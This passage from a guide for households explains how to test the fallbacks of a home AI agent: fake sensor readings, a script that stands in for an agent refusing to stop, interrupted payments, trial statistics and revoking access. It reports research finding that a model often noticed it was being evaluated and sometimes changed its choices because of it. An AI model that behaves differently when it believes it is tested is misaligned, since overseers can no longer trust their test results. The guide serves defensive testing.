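The household should run the wrong-answer test in the simulated house first. The owner feeds the agent a steady 20°C while the independent thermometer falls to 15°C, and can speed up the simulated clock to shorten the two-hour wait. The owner can then repeat the test with real devices by giving the agent a false reading on a warm day, when a mistake won't leave anyone cold.

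A short script on the hub can stand in for an agent that refuses a stop command. It switches a lamp back on every 30 seconds and ignores every request to stop. The script should control the lamp through the same kind of permission as the agent, so that revoking the permission stops it. The adults first make the lamp safe by hand, then revoke the script's access from a phone on mobile data. The script should switch itself off after two hours in case they can't stop it.

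To test payments, the owner asks the agent to move €1 between the owner's own accounts and interrupts it at different moments, such as before it sends the transfer, after sending but before the bank replies, or after the reply but before it logs the result. Xu injected faults at similar points and also made the storage for the agent's records fail. When that storage failed, the system with the most safeguards left the action unresolved in 75 of 100 trials, so the household should also try one run with a full disk. Even if the agent seems to have finished correctly, the owner checks the bank's records for a second €1 transfer.

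### What a pass proves

A successful drill shows that the fallback worked once, for those people and in those conditions. To estimate how often it would fail, the household needs many trials. Suppose it runs n independent trials and none fails. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the 95% level, solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 60 trials, p is 4.9%. If the true failure rate were 4.9%, 60 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For larger numbers of trials, 3 divided by the number of trials is nearly equal to p.

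| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

At one drill a month, 60 trials would take five years. One failure among them would raise the upper bound to about 8%. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the function. If a household used its front-door key twice a day and the key failed 5% of the time, the household would be locked out about three times a month. A backup for a rare event can be less reliable, as long as something else protects people when it fails.

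The trials also have to be independent. Turning the key 60 times in one afternoon tests only one person and one dry lock, so the lock could still stick in January. The hub sends the agent 20 sample requests every night, or 60 in three days, but one change to the model could affect all of them.

Drills are better at finding common and serious mistakes than at proving that a failure is rare, because no household will run enough of them to do that. A single failure can be enough to act on. If the neighbour's key doesn't turn, the household can have a new one cut without repeating the test.

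### When the agent recognises the test

Test statistics are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

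A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, but Anthropic's own measurements suggest that Mythos 5.2 sometimes acts on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity in its audits and found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model was more careful during tests or behaved differently in some other way.

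A household agent has many clues that it is being tested, such as a calendar entry called "Agent test, 7 p.m." or a device named "dummy lock". The owner can keep the drill dates on paper and give the simulated devices ordinary names, but can't be sure that the agent hasn't noticed the test. If the real agent passes the refused-stop test, that is therefore weak evidence that it will stop in an emergency.

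Tests of manual control avoid the problem because what the agent has concluded about the situation doesn't affect whether, for example, a metal key turns the bolt. The household should therefore put most of its testing effort into the keys, wall controls, stop tap and card keys, and into revocation.

Testing revocation takes more care, because asking the agent to try a command proves little. If it replies that it no longer has access, it may be wrong or may not have tried. In their October study, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent a temporary token that an authorised user could cancel in Home Assistant's settings. The household can issue such a token to a script that sends a harmless command to a lamp every minute. After the owner cancels the token, the time of the last successful command shows how long the permission lasted.

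The lock maker, the bank and the mail company may not let a script remove the agent's access. In that case, the owner removes the agent on the account page, then checks the company's list of connected apps and its record of recent activity. The owner should do this on a quiet day, with no payment or booking under way. The test fails if the agent acts after its permission should have expired, even if the action does no harm. Each account needs its own test, because a pass at the lock maker doesn't show that the bank has also cut off access. The owner should repeat all the tests once a year and whenever a company changes its login system.
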